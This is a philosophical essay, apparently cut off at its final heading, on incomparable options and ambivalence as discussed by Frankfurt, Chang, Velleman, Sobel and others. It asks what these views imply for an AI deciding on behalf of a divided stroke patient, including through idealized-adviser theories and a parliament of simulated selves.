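Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the student has made no mistake. The student could know exactly what would happen to his mother and to the war effort and still not know how to weigh one against the other. According to Wang, many decision theorists now accept that a rational person can have such gaps in their preferences.

These gaps can lead to bad trades, but such trades are easier to avoid than those caused by a cycle. Suppose the woman has no preference between home and a nursing home room, whether or not the room has a garden view. She could swap a room with a view for home, then swap home for a room without a view, and end up worse off than when she began. She can avoid this just by refusing the second swap, which she had no wish to make anyway. Someone whose wishes form a cycle can escape the money pump only by refusing a trade they want.

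A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that there is a fact about how the student's options compare, and that his choice is hard only because he doesn't know it. The small improvement test can't refute them, because ignorance can produce the same result. If you can't tell by hand which of two parcels is heavier, adding a gram to one won't help, even though their weights differ by some exact amount. Wang answers that the student's choice would remain hard even if he could predict the consequences perfectly. An epistemicist can reply that the student still wouldn't know how much his mother's happiness matters compared with the war.

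The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person can't rank some options because they are "on a par", not because he is ignorant. Options on a par are close in value but can't be compared precisely. The reasons the world provides then don't settle the choice, but a person can create a new reason by committing to one option. If the student commits to being the kind of son who stays, Chang thinks he gains a new reason to stay rather than discovering that staying was better all along.

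The difference between these views matters for an AI acting on extrapolated volition. If the epistemicists are right, a sufficiently informed version of the woman would have a ranking, and the AI could look for it. If Chang is right, she could know everything and still have to commit herself to one option. The AI could simulate her doing so, but in another simulation she might commit to the other option with just as much justification. The AI would then need to explain why a commitment made only in a simulation binds the actual woman.

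### Can an AI tell that a choice is hard?

In a paper presented at a 2026 conference, Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers can't identify options as incomparable, and that even if they could, they could resolve the choice only by picking arbitrarily.

The identification problem is easiest to see in an agent that gives each option a single score. Suppose it rates the woman's options out of 10 for independence and company:

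| Option | Independence | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 8 | 3 |
| Nursing home | 4 | 7 |
| Nursing home with better activities | 4 | 7.5 |

With equal weights, home and the ordinary nursing home both average 5.5, so the agent can only treat them as tied. Better activities raise the nursing home's average to 5.75, so the agent chooses it. The agent fails the small improvement test because comparing single scores can only rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another.

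Some systems instead list every option that no other option beats in every respect, known as the Pareto optimal options. Home and the nursing home would both be on that list, but so would many pairs that are easy to rank, so the list doesn't separate hard choices from obvious ones. In Wang's example, the choice is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and a Pareto test keeps both options because the cake is better in one respect.

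Wang suggests a possible remedy: an agent that contains several scoring rules and forms a preference only when they all agree. One rule might give independence 60 percent of the weight and another 40 percent. The first scores home at 6.0 and the improved nursing home at 5.4, while the second scores them at 5.0 and 6.1. The agent reports that it can't rank them, as it would have before the improvement, so it passes the test. But the result depends on the range of weights that someone chose. If the two rules gave independence 52 and 48 percent, both would score the improved nursing home higher, and the agent would prefer it without reporting any difficulty.

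The idea draws on a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which a divided person is like a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking. The woman could have one ranking of the three places based on independence, another based on company and a third based on sparing her daughter. If the AI takes a majority vote of these rankings on each pair of places, it finds a cycle. If it requires unanimity, it finds that she can't rank the three places. The kind of conflict the AI reports can therefore depend on how it combines the same considerations.

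Language models will readily say that Sartre's student faces a hard choice and explain why, which seems to be a counterexample to Wang. Wang grants that they do this but replies that a language model has no stake in the outcome and is only playing the part of someone who decides. That matters less for a surrogate, which is supposed to represent the woman's objectives and needs none of its own. It needs to say that a choice is hard if and only if her preferences leave it open.

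Current evidence suggests that models are unreliable at recognizing when a person's preferences don't settle a choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Someone who ranks apples first, then bananas, cherries and dates, for example, might or might not prefer an apple and a date to a banana and a cherry. When the ranking didn't settle the answer, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

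Models can also make the opposite mistake: in another task, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B sometimes stopped searching too early and called two items incomparable when the stated preferences did rank them. These tests concern missing information more than conflicting values, since the person might have a firm preference that the list omits. Newer models may also do better. Still, a model's failure to rank two options doesn't show that the person is unable to rank them.

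The way developers collect training data may be part of the cause. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that preference data for aligning AI generally force people to choose, with no way to say that two options are incomparable, so a rational person can look inconsistent. Wang doubts that adding that answer would solve the problem, because few people can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. But developers could ask a follow-up question in which one option is slightly improved. This would help separate incomparability from indifference, though separating it from uncertainty would remain difficult.

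So the identification problem applies to an agent that reduces everything to one score, but it looks more like a design fault than a permanent limit on AI. Wang also thinks it may be solvable, and that the resolution problem is harder.

Wang uses "resolving" a hard choice to mean going from no preference to a preference through deliberation that changes the person deliberating. If Sartre's student reconsiders his priorities and decides to fight, he has partly remade himself. Wang argues that no known AI can revise its own objectives in this way, because even systems that modify their goals do so under rules that humans set. An AI can still select an option by tossing a coin or falling back on a single scoring rule, but this doesn't resolve the choice in Wang's sense.

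Wang is unsure whether anyone should build an AI that could do more. It might be useful where decisions come too fast for a human to help, but it might also revise its objectives badly, and some choices between values may belong to humans alone. A surrogate AI that changed its own priorities until it favoured resuscitation would also leave the woman's preferences as divided as before.

### What it would take to resolve each conflict

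To resolve a cycle, an AI has to set aside at least one of the person's real preferences. It can use a formal method to choose which one, for example by making the smallest possible change. The person might accept the resulting ranking once they see the cycle, but until they do, the ranking comes partly from the method. If the AI only needs to avoid the money pump, it can leave all three preferences alone and stop trading.

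With a self-frustrating wish, the AI has to decide how much each possible self counts and whether to measure regret or satisfaction. It can't expect the person's approval afterwards, since they will object whatever it does. It could instead try to prevent the reversal, perhaps by persuading Cheragh to keep her old literary standards after she writes the novel. But that would be changing her to fit the choice, and the AI would need a warrant for that too.

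When a person can't rank the options, resolving the conflict means finding a hidden ranking if the epistemicists are right, or forming a new one if Chang is right. Picking at random does neither, though Wang thinks it is perfectly acceptable for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. If an AI decided at random whether the doctors should resuscitate the woman, the doctors would have an instruction to follow, but it would be false to tell them that she had wanted this.

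## Frankfurt on ambivalence, and his critics

A person's choices show which desires move them, but not whether they endorse those desires. A smoker who is trying to quit may light a cigarette every morning and still wish the craving would go away. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built his account of inner conflict on this difference. If he is right, an AI acting for the woman who has had a stroke needs to know whether she accepts each desire as her own, as well as how strongly she wants to live and how strongly she wants the doctors to let her die.

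### Accepted and rejected desires

Frankfurt calls a desire for a thing or action a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. The smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire to be rid of that desire. She may also want her desire for good health to be the one that moves her to act. This is a second-order volition, his term for wanting a particular desire to govern what one does.

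To identify with a desire is to accept it as one's own. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, says that people usually do this without noticing, sometimes with approval and sometimes in weary resignation. Once a person identifies with a desire, satisfying it has some place among their priorities, though perhaps a low one. If they reject the desire, satisfying it has no place among them. A rejected desire may still be strong enough to determine what the person does, but it has no legitimate authority over them.

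In Frankfurt's example, a father who loves his son suddenly has a desire to kill him. The desire horrifies the father, and he does all he can to keep it from affecting his actions. Some philosophers hold that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it, which would mean the father has a weak reason to shoot his son, outweighed by much stronger reasons not to. Frankfurt finds this preposterous. He thinks the father has no reason at all to shoot, because a desire by itself gives a person only the problem of whether to accept or reject it.

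This matters for any AI that weighs desires by their strength. If the AI scored the father's wish for his son to live at 0.9 and his urge to kill him at 0.1, it would protect the son. If the urge grew to 0.95, the AI would help kill the son. On Frankfurt's account, the urge counts for nothing, however strong it is. Yudkowsky's discount for muddle doesn't have this effect, because it depends on how consistent a wish is, not on whether the person has rejected it.

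Yudkowsky's Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, which puts him in much the same position as the father. He has already sided against his hatred, so an AI that ignored the hatred would be following a choice he made himself. Frankfurt doesn't discuss agents who act for someone else, but his account seems to imply that only the person who has a desire can reject it. If an AI rejected one of the woman's desires on her behalf, she would still identify with both.

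### Two conditions for ambivalence

Taking a side is what an ambivalent person has not managed to do. Frankfurt sets two conditions for ambivalence in *The Faintest Passion*, a 1992 essay that Feldman and Hazlett discuss in *In Defense of Ambivalence*. First, the two tendencies must be inherently opposed, so that they would conflict whatever the person's circumstances. Second, both must be the person's own. Many conflicts of desire fail one condition or the other:

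| Conflict | Inherently opposed? | Does the person accept both desires? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants two burgers but can afford only one | No | Yes |
| Someone who is trying to quit smoking craves a cigarette | Yes | No |
| Someone loves a person and also wishes they didn't | Yes | Yes |

Only the last of these people is ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense. The smoker is fighting a craving but isn't divided about which side she is on. Ambivalence also differs from indifference. Swindell's *Ambivalence* (2010) gives the example of Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, who desires Marie and neither endorses nor rejects that desire, but feels no conflict about it.

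According to Frankfurt, an ambivalent person neither prefers one option nor likes both equally. In decision theory, the options are incomparable for that person. But the small improvement test, which detects incomparability, doesn't measure how someone regards their own desires. A person could be unable to rank two holidays yet not care enough about either to be divided.

The first condition is harder to apply than it looks. Feldman and Hazlett imagine Sergio, who has been going out with David for a few months. They dance, hike and cook together, but David gets annoyed when Sergio wants to discuss ideas, and part of Sergio wants to break up. One could object that Sergio really wants a partner who is both fun and serious, and has simply been unlucky. Feldman and Hazlett reply that by this standard almost nobody would be ambivalent. Someone torn about smoking would really want only pleasure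 and good health, and it just happens that smokers can't count on both.

Even so, the deeper description could help an AI. If the woman's wishes about her grandchildren and her daughter conflict only because her daughter would have to look after her, paid nursing might satisfy both. But once her heart has stopped, no arrangement could satisfy both her wish for resuscitation and her wish to be let go. So an AI has a reason to look early for ways to change her circumstances, before it treats her as ambivalent and long before it considers changing her.

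### Why Frankfurt calls ambivalence a disease

Frankfurt calls ambivalence "a disease of the will". For him, the healthy state is wholeheartedness, in which a person is firmly on one side of any conflict among their desires. The opposing desire doesn't have to disappear or even weaken. Frankfurt compares making up one's mind to a body healing, except that a body gets rid of an infection, while a person may still have the desire they rejected. He describes wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction with oneself, meaning an absence of restlessness rather than pleasure or pride.

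In one argument, Frankfurt compares ambivalence to holding contradictory beliefs. If you believe it is raining and that it isn't, one of your beliefs must be false. Likewise, if Sergio wants to stay with David and to leave him, one of his desires must go unsatisfied. Feldman and Hazlett answer that inconsistent beliefs can be harmless or even sensible. An author may believe every statement in her book and also believe, out of modesty, that the book contains at least one mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, but she would hardly be better off if she gave up her modesty or stopped believing what she wrote.

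Frankfurt also argues that ambivalence makes people ineffective and leads them to betray themselves, because whatever they do goes against part of their own will. Feldman and Hazlett reply that an ambivalent person can still weigh the pros and cons, choose, and act. The person won't act from a unified will, but they see no reason to think this makes the person's life worse. Sergio may be affectionate one day and cold the next, but that could be more of a problem for David than for him.

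In his lectures, Frankfurt connects wholeheartedness with freedom. A person's will is free when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by, and he thinks a wholehearted person has as much freedom as people can conceive of. Feldman and Hazlett point out that someone alone on a desert island also has a kind of freedom, from law and social custom. They add that it isn't obvious why either kind must be good for the person who has it.

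His argument about truth has the most direct consequences for an AI. Frankfurt says that a person's ambivalence prevents "there being a certain truth about him at all", meaning a truth about what he really wants. Feldman and Hazlett deny that this is bad for him. A man losing his hair is no worse off while he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and no better off once he is clearly bald. They may be right about the ambivalent person's welfare. But if Frankfurt is right that the truth is missing, an AI whose warrant depends on what a person really wants still has a problem. Even if it had enough data to predict everything the woman would say and do, there would be no fact about which outcome she really wanted.

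Frankfurt also called it a necessary truth that "we wholeheartedly desire to be wholehearted", according to the blog post *A Note on Wholeheartedness* (2010). If so, the woman is undivided in wanting her division to end, and an AI might be justified in helping her end it, though not in favouring either side. The post questions the claim because some people seem ambivalent when others urge them to be wholehearted, which would be odd if everyone already had this desire. Frankfurt himself conceded that it is sometimes only reasonable to be drawn in several directions. He denied only that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake.

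### Can a person decide to stop being ambivalent?

Suppose the woman recovered enough to tell her doctors that she had decided in favour of resuscitation. Frankfurt's writings don make clear whether this would end her ambivalence. His earlier essays treat making up one's mind as the way to overcome inner division, and Feldman and Hazlett read him as holding that identification is voluntary. But he wrote that a person who makes up his mind "seeks" to become whole, which allows for failure. In 1982, he had already compared deciding to care about something with deciding to give up smoking, which doesn't guarantee that one will.

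Frankfurt is clearer in the later lectures, where he says that a person's will doesn't change just because they resolve that it should. His main example is love, by which he means an involuntary concern for something for its own sake, whether that is a person, an ideal or life itself. Nobody can start or stop loving merely by deciding to. People can sometimes take steps that make love more or less likely, but sometimes nothing they do has any effect.

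On this later view, a person can decide what to do without settling what they want. The woman's wish to live comes from love of her grandchildren and probably from the love of living that Frankfurt thinks almost everyone has. Her wish to be let go comes from love of her daughter. Because both wishes come from love, her ambivalence is the kind that a decision is least likely to end. If she chose resuscitation, the doctors would know what to do, but she might be as divided as before.

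Frankfurt doesn't say so, but it seems to follow that an AI couldn't end her ambivalence by deciding for her. If her own decision doesn't unify her will, someone else's won't either. The AI could try to weaken one of her loves by indirect means, but then it would be changing her instead of finding out what she wants. Simulating her decision wouldn't help, because the simulated woman could also decide and still be ambivalent.

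This doesn't show that the AI should do nothing, because if she doesn't fully want either outcome, she doesn't fully want the one that inaction would produce. It also doesn't mean that her own decision would count for no more than the AI's. Doctors would normally follow a competent patient's choice even if she was still torn, because the choice is hers to make. That authority doesn't depend on a unified will, and the AI doesn't automatically share it.

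### Identifying and willing

Swindell objects that Frankfurt conflates two decisions. The first is whether to identify with a desire or reject it. The second, which Swindell calls willing, is which of the desires a person identifies with should move them to act now. In some passages, Frankfurt describes the ambivalent person as undecided whether to be for or against a desire. In others, he advises ambivalent people to stop trying to have things both ways and to find some coherent order, as if they already accepted both desires and only needed to rank them.

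In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must kill his daughter Iphigenia or fail his army. He already accepts both his love for her and his loyalty to his men, but has trouble choosing between them. It wouldn't help to tell him to treat his love for his daughter the way the father in Frankfurt's example treats his urge to kill.

Another of Swindell's cases resembles the woman's. Mr X, a youthful man of 70, was paralysed from the neck down after a car accident and needed a ventilator to stay alive. His family, his doctors and an ethicist talked with him over several weeks about whether to withdraw it. He wanted to live but also wanted to avoid living like that, and he could not decide which desire to act on. Swindell calls this paralyzing ambivalence.

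Residual ambivalence is less severe. In Swindell's example, a man is engaged to the mother of his young daughter when he begins to feel called to the priesthood. He decides to stay with his family, starts therapy with his fiancée to strengthen their relationship, and thinks about something else when he feels like looking at a website for priests. Yet he still feels drawn to the Church when he drives past one of its buildings.

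Swindell doesn't discuss surrogates, but a surrogate would need to tell these two men apart. The engaged man has made a choice that a surrogate can carry out, and his lingering wish to be a priest doesn't cancel it, whereas Mr X has made no such choice. So an AI can't conclude that it lacks warrant to act just because a person still feels torn.

Frankfurt could answer that his account covers both decisions. In the lectures, he says that identifying with a desire gives it some place in a person's priorities, even if a low one, so someone could settle a conflict by ranking one accepted desire below another. But in *The Faintest Passion*, he says that a wholehearted person must be on one side of the conflict and no other. It's unclear whether a man who ranks his daughter second is still partly on her side. If he is, and Frankfurt would still call him wholehearted, then wholeheartedness is compatible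 with much of what Swindell calls residual ambivalence.

### Is a divided will defective?

Feldman and Hazlett ask whether wholeheartedness is normally the better bet for a person's well-being. They think the answer is no if there is a recognizable pattern of ordinary cases in which ambivalence is better. They don't try to show that ambivalence is usually good for people. Sergio might fit such a pattern. If he were wholehearted, he might leave David and be miserably lonely, or commit himself and become blind to David's faults.

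In their weightier case, John grew up in an Inuit community in Canada and loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college, he came to care just as deeply about animal welfare. When he returns home one summer around the time of the hunt, he is torn about whether to take part. Feldman and Hazlett argue that if he sided wholeheartedly with either love, he would betray the other, which might persist but feel alien to him. He would also lose the combination of concerns that makes him who he is. In their view, he is ambivalent because he responds to two real goods, and someone who took one side would miss one of them.

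Frankfurt has a reply to the last point. He says in the lectures that people recognize many things as valuable but don't care about them, because those things don't fit into their lives. John could therefore join the hunt wholeheartedly and still recognize the value of a whale's life. Feldman and Hazlett can respond that recognizing a value is less than loving it, and that John can't keep both loves without being divided. That seems right, but it leaves open whether losing one love would be worse for John than staying divided. The answer probably varies from person to person.

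If Feldman and Hazlett are right, an AI that resolved John's ambivalence could leave him worse off, whichever side it chose. But John still has to join the hunt or stay behind, and they expect him to choose rationally while remaining torn. This suggests, though they don't say it, that an agent could still act for someone who is ambivalent. The agent could make a reasonable choice between two things the person loves, as long as it left both loves intact and didn't claim that the outcome was what the person really wanted. Rodogno's *Attachments and the moral psychology of internal conflicts* also explains inner conflict through a person's attachments, and questions whether people should always resolve it.

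Coates, in *In Praise of Ambivalence*, responds to the charges that ambivalence undermines autonomy, stops people from fully affirming their lives and choices, and makes them defeat their own purposes. He argues that an ambivalent person can still resolve to do something and affirm it in a way that matters, and that ambivalence doesn't guarantee self-defeat. He has also argued that in many common circumstances, wholeheartedness is the defect. Most people, for example, would think worse of Agamemnon if he had sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia without reluctance than if he had done it in anguish.

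Since Frankfurt allows that ambivalence is sometimes reasonable, he could say that the fault lies in Agamemnon's situation, and that his divided will is a fitting response to it, like pain after an injury. But a body that feels pain when injured is working properly. If ambivalence is similar, it may be unpleasant and inconvenient, but it isn't a disease. An AI that accepted Coates's view would have to be careful with answers that show no conflict. If its model of an idealized Agamemnon showed no conflict about the sacrifice, the model might have left out his concern for his daughter.

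Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) defends a more extreme kind of ambivalence. His example comes from the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent infiltrates the Mafia and comes to value his friendships there and the life of a criminal. Going beyond the film, Gunnarsson supposes that Brasco weighs everything and still can't favour either life or judge them equally good. He describes five ways to respond. The last column of the table below applies them to the woman, supposing she recovers somewhat and is torn between living at home and living with her daughter.

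| Response | Brasco | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Chooses one life, and the attractions of the other stop counting for him | Lives at home and no longer cares about the company at her daughter's house |
| Transformation | Finds a mostly lawful life with some of the excitement of crime, and has no regrets | Moves to a flat near her daughter and has no regrets |
| Residual ambivalence | Chooses one life or a compromise, but feels the loss of what he gave up | Lives at home and misses the company |
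| Division | Leads both lives separately and stops comparing them | Spends half the year in each place and stops comparing them |
| Radical ambivalence | Leads both lives separately and keeps trying to decide between them | Spends half the year in each place and keeps trying to decide |

Gunnarsson argues that only radical ambivalence allows Brasco to be true to himself. Brasco embraces two opposed ways of life and is trying to decide between them, and each of the other responses would require him to give up part of that. Frankfurt says that ambivalence is a form of self-betrayal, but Gunnarsson thinks that demanding that Brasco give it up would be demanding that he betray himself. To show that such a life is possible, Gunnarsson imagines Brasco as a policeman in Berlin on weekdays and a criminal in New York on weekends, who acts decisively in both roles because neither job undoes the other.

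Gunnarsson acknowledges that the argument has limits. Frankfurt can insist that until Brasco takes a side, he hasn't made himself into anyone he could be true to. Gunnarsson finds this implausible, since Brasco has already embraced some of his desires and rejected others. The argument also fails if Brasco's nature, apart from his values, inclines him strongly to one life. And being true to oneself doesn't outweigh every other consideration, which matters here because Brasco's crimes have victims.

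On Gunnarsson's view, an agent that chose a side on someone's behalf would seem to betray the person as they are now. If the person can have both options in turn, the agent could help them do that and leave the question open. That might work for the woman's living arrangements, but she can't try both outcomes of a cardiac arrest.

A milder defence of ambivalence is that a person can be wholeheartedly ambivalent. Someone torn between two loves might accept being torn and make sense of both as parts of one life. On this view, people suffer when the self falls apart, which ambivalence doesn't always cause. Frankfurt denies that anyone can wholeheartedly want to be ambivalent. But if John refused without hesitation a pill that would remove either his love of the hunt or his love of animals, he would seem wholehearted about staying as he is. Frankfurt could reply that John wants to keep both loves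 but would gladly lose the conflict between them if he could. Feldman and Hazlett think he couldn't, because his two loves can't exist without the conflict.

So even if the woman is divided about resuscitation, her attitude to being divided could be clear. If she accepts it as part of loving her family, an AI that pushed her to take a side would be acting against something she wholeheartedly wants. If she hates being torn and would be grateful for any answer, the AI might serve her by choosing one. The AI would need to ask her how she feels about being divided, or estimate it, separately from her views on resuscitation.

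### Repression mistaken for unity

People can also seem wholehearted when they have only hidden one side of a conflict from themselves. In *Identification and Identity* (2001), reprinted in *Self to Self*, the philosopher J. David Velleman discusses a patient of Sigmund Freud's known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. He often had thoughts of harm coming to his father, but he insisted that they were merely "trains of thought" and not wishes, and told Freud that such thoughts were foreign and repugnant to him. He turned his hostility on Freud and himself, and his symptoms included repeatedly doing something and then undoing it.

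Freud thought the Rat Man fell ill because he repressed his hatred, which let it survive unmixed with his love and keep pulling him in the opposite direction. Velleman concludes that the Rat Man suffered from something like Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence, since Frankfurt also tells people to separate themselves from one of their competing desires.

Velleman acknowledges the obvious defence that the Rat Man hid his hatred from himself, whereas Frankfurt would have had him face it and consciously reject it. But Frankfurt's lectures weaken this defence, because he says in them that people sometimes unknowingly push unacceptable desires away by a kind of psychic immune response, and put up "barriers of repression and inhibition". Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, defends Frankfurt by appealing to his earlier work, which Davenport finds more convincing, but agrees that Frankfurt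 is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, extends Velleman's criticism to forgiveness, arguing that an important kind of forgiveness, of oneself or of others, involves ambivalence that an ideal of wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate.

Velleman also suspects that people find wholeheartedness attractive because they would like to be simpler than they are. Frankfurt holds that some concerns are so central to a person that someone who sacrifices one, as Agamemnon does, is in a sense no longer the same person. Velleman replies that the legend would lose much of its power if the man who sacrificed Iphigenia were not the same man his wife later murdered. If Velleman is right, a person can lose a central concern, or live with two that conflict, and still be the same person.

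Velleman's worry about repression also applies to an AI that models an idealized version of someone. Suppose the idealized woman wants only to live and regards her old wish to be let go as foreign to her. She might have thought about that wish and rejected it, as Fred would reject his hatred. Or, like the Rat Man, she might still have the wish but no longer acknowledge it. The final answer would be the same in both cases, so the AI would have to examine how she came to disown the wish.

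## Whether knowledge and reflection would remove the conflict

Knowledge can end an inner conflict if one side of it rests on a mistake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. If she were torn between marrying him and taking a job abroad, learning this might settle the matter. Similarly, suppose the woman who has had a stroke wants the doctors to let her die only because she thinks her daughter would have to give up work to look after her. If insurance would pay for a nurse, an AI that knew this could treat her as wanting resuscitation.

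Self-knowledge can have the same effect. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes they want this out of the goodness of their heart. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind.

### Why Fred's conflict disappears

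Fred's plan to kill Steve is a harder case, because Fred has to lose a desire as well as a false belief. Yudkowsky leaves the plan out of Fred's volition because it comes from a hatred that Fred hopes to outgrow, and because it would horrify a Fred with less hatred. Fred imagines that he will outgrow the hatred by becoming a celestial being of pure energy, but he would still hope to outgrow it if he learned that such beings are a myth.

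The horror would prove little by itself, because if an AI weakens almost any desire enough, the person will stop wanting whatever that desire led them to want. If an AI weakened the woman's love for her daughter, she might no longer want the doctors to let her go, and if it weakened her love for her grandchildren, she might no longer want resuscitation. The AI is justified in weakening Fred's hatred because he already hopes to lose it, but the woman doesn't hope to lose either of her loves.

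It also matters that Fred would keep his hope after he stopped believing in celestial beings. If he gave it up, the AI would have to choose between the present Fred, who wants to be rid of his hatred, and a better-informed Fred who is content with it. Yudkowsky makes the case easier by stipulating that Fred's stated reason, that Steve hurts people, is only a rationalization. If Fred also sincerely wanted to protect people from Steve, he might still be torn about killing him once the hatred was gone.

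### Conflicts that survive, and new ones

People who know what their options are like may still not know how much one thing matters compared with another. Sobel's defence of idealization helps explain why. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream people like best. They might cleanse their palates between flavours, taste each one when equally hungry, and try them in different orders. Each precaution gives them a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour is like, but none guarantees that they will have a favourite.

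Sobel replies to the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good for a person should want to improve those desires first. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right. Sobel answers that a desire based on false information is, in a sense, not a desire for the option as it is. The woman may want to be resuscitated because she imagines a life very different from the one she would have.

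This answer justifies giving the AI's model of her an accurate picture of life after resuscitation. It doesn't justify further changes that serve only to leave her with a single wish. An AI that kept adjusting its model until the conflict disappeared would be assuming that she really wanted one thing all along, when it was supposed to find out whether she did.

Knowledge can also create conflict. Suppose the woman had wanted resuscitation without reservation, because she expected a quick recovery and thought her daughter would be glad to help. She then learns that her daughter would have to leave a job she loves, and also that her daughter would grieve for years if she died. Each option now has a drawback she didn't know about. More knowledge can also reveal new things to want. Sobel mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. A fully informed person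 would know of many such things, including careers and friendships, and couldn't have them all.

The wish to be a better person can itself contain conflicts. Yudkowsky says that taking this wish into account can make someone's volition more predictable. For example, you might be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but predictably move to Australia if you were nicer. It can also make a volition less predictable, because uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect millions of other decisions. Taking the wish into account could similarly reduce or increase conflict. The woman may wish she were better at accepting help, which favours resuscitation, and also wish she thought less about herself, which might count against it.

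The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that people's ideals can conflict with their present motives, and that accounts of informed desire can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of their motives. If so, an AI that extrapolates the woman's motives will take her ideals into account. But her ideals then have no automatic authority over her other motives, and if they are at odds, the AI has more conflict to deal with than before.

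### Can one adviser compare every life?

CEV resembles ideal-adviser theories, an older family of theories about what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) sets out and criticizes Peter Railton's version, in which your good is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to want. This differs from what the informed version would want for itself. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The informed self may want to spend its days on hard problems, but that has little bearing on what life would be good for the labourer.

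Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's work, describes her objection that people may not care what their idealized adviser wants for them. For example, someone who freely points out their friends' faults may lack empathy. The adviser needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes the friends, and so may give advice that the actual person doesn't care about. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, does without an adviser and gives priority to the desires a person identifies with most strongly. That might help someone torn between a deep concern and a passing one, but the woman identifies strongly with both of her loves.

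Rosati's other objection is that no single adviser could fairly compare some lives. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change your tastes, but someone deciding whether to spend their life noticing how other people feel or stubbornly ignoring it is also deciding which of their own feelings to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. He adds that a theory could avoid the objection by giving the adviser only the knowledge the actual person is capable of having.

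Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. One of his concerns is how an adviser could learn what every possible life is like. If the adviser lived them one after another, the earlier lives would distort the experience of the later ones. An adviser who remembered many first kisses, for example, could not experience another as someone who had never been kissed. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a new point of view may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad.

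Sobel also points out that people's outlooks change over time, so each person would have many informed versions that might disagree. Finally, an adviser used to near-perfection might judge the actual person's life so limited that the person would be better off dead. This mistake would be especially bad in the woman's case, where the question is whether she should live.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step and replies that it assumes the adviser must never make a mistake. If the adviser only has to be good enough, incomplete information may be acceptable. This reply seems right for an AI that has slightly misjudged what a life would be like, but it doesn't help if two equally accurate versions of the woman disagree because they care about different things. A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that when some informed versions recommend one life and others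 another, the two lives may be incomparable for that person. On this view, the disagreement is information about the person, and the AI shouldn't assume that a better simulation would remove it.

In 2009, Sobel still thought informed desires offered the most plausible account of well-being available, despite the objections he and others had raised.

### A parliament of one person

Some defenders of CEV reply to Sobel by giving several versions of the person a say. They borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament whose members represent different views. The AI simulates the person from several starting points in their life and along several paths of development. It then appoints some of these versions to a parliament, where they vote and make deals. No member has to live every life and forget each one, and the AI has a way to combine their views.

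Bargaining can produce a better result than asking each version of the woman for a yes or no. Suppose some versions want resuscitation, while others oppose it mainly because she would move in with her daughter afterwards. The opponents might agree to resuscitation if the others agreed that she would go to a nursing home instead. Every version would then accept a plan that protected what it cared about most. An AI could look for such plans even without a parliament.

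If the versions can't reach a deal, the result can depend on how seats are allocated. Suppose the versions extrapolated from the woman at 40 and at 60 would want the doctors to let her go, while the one extrapolated from last year would want resuscitation. With one seat each, letting go wins by two votes to one. If last year's version gets three seats because it is the most recent, resuscitation wins by three votes to two. The designers would need a reason to choose one allocation over the other, and they may not find it in the woman's wishes, since she could be divided about which period of her life should count most.

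The parliament is also better at dealing with spread, meaning disagreement between versions, than with conflict within each version. If half of the simulated versions are firmly for resuscitation and half are firmly against, their votes can be counted. But in the woman's case, every version might want both outcomes. The members could then agree completely about her situation, and each could still be unable to vote.

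The parliament's defenders offer it as a way for an AI to learn what someone values, not as a definition of what is good for them. They say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. The woman might well want to know too, but a vote of three to two would show her how her possible selves differ without showing that she really wants what the majority wants.

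It is also unclear why the members would act in her interests. Shemmer raises a similar problem for a single adviser, who might want strange things for the actual person. A theory can't simply require the adviser to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory is trying to define. Members of a parliament might likewise promote the lives they know and like. So except where it finds a compromise, a parliament moves the woman's conflict into the choice of members, seats and voting rules.

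### Choosing one's ideal self

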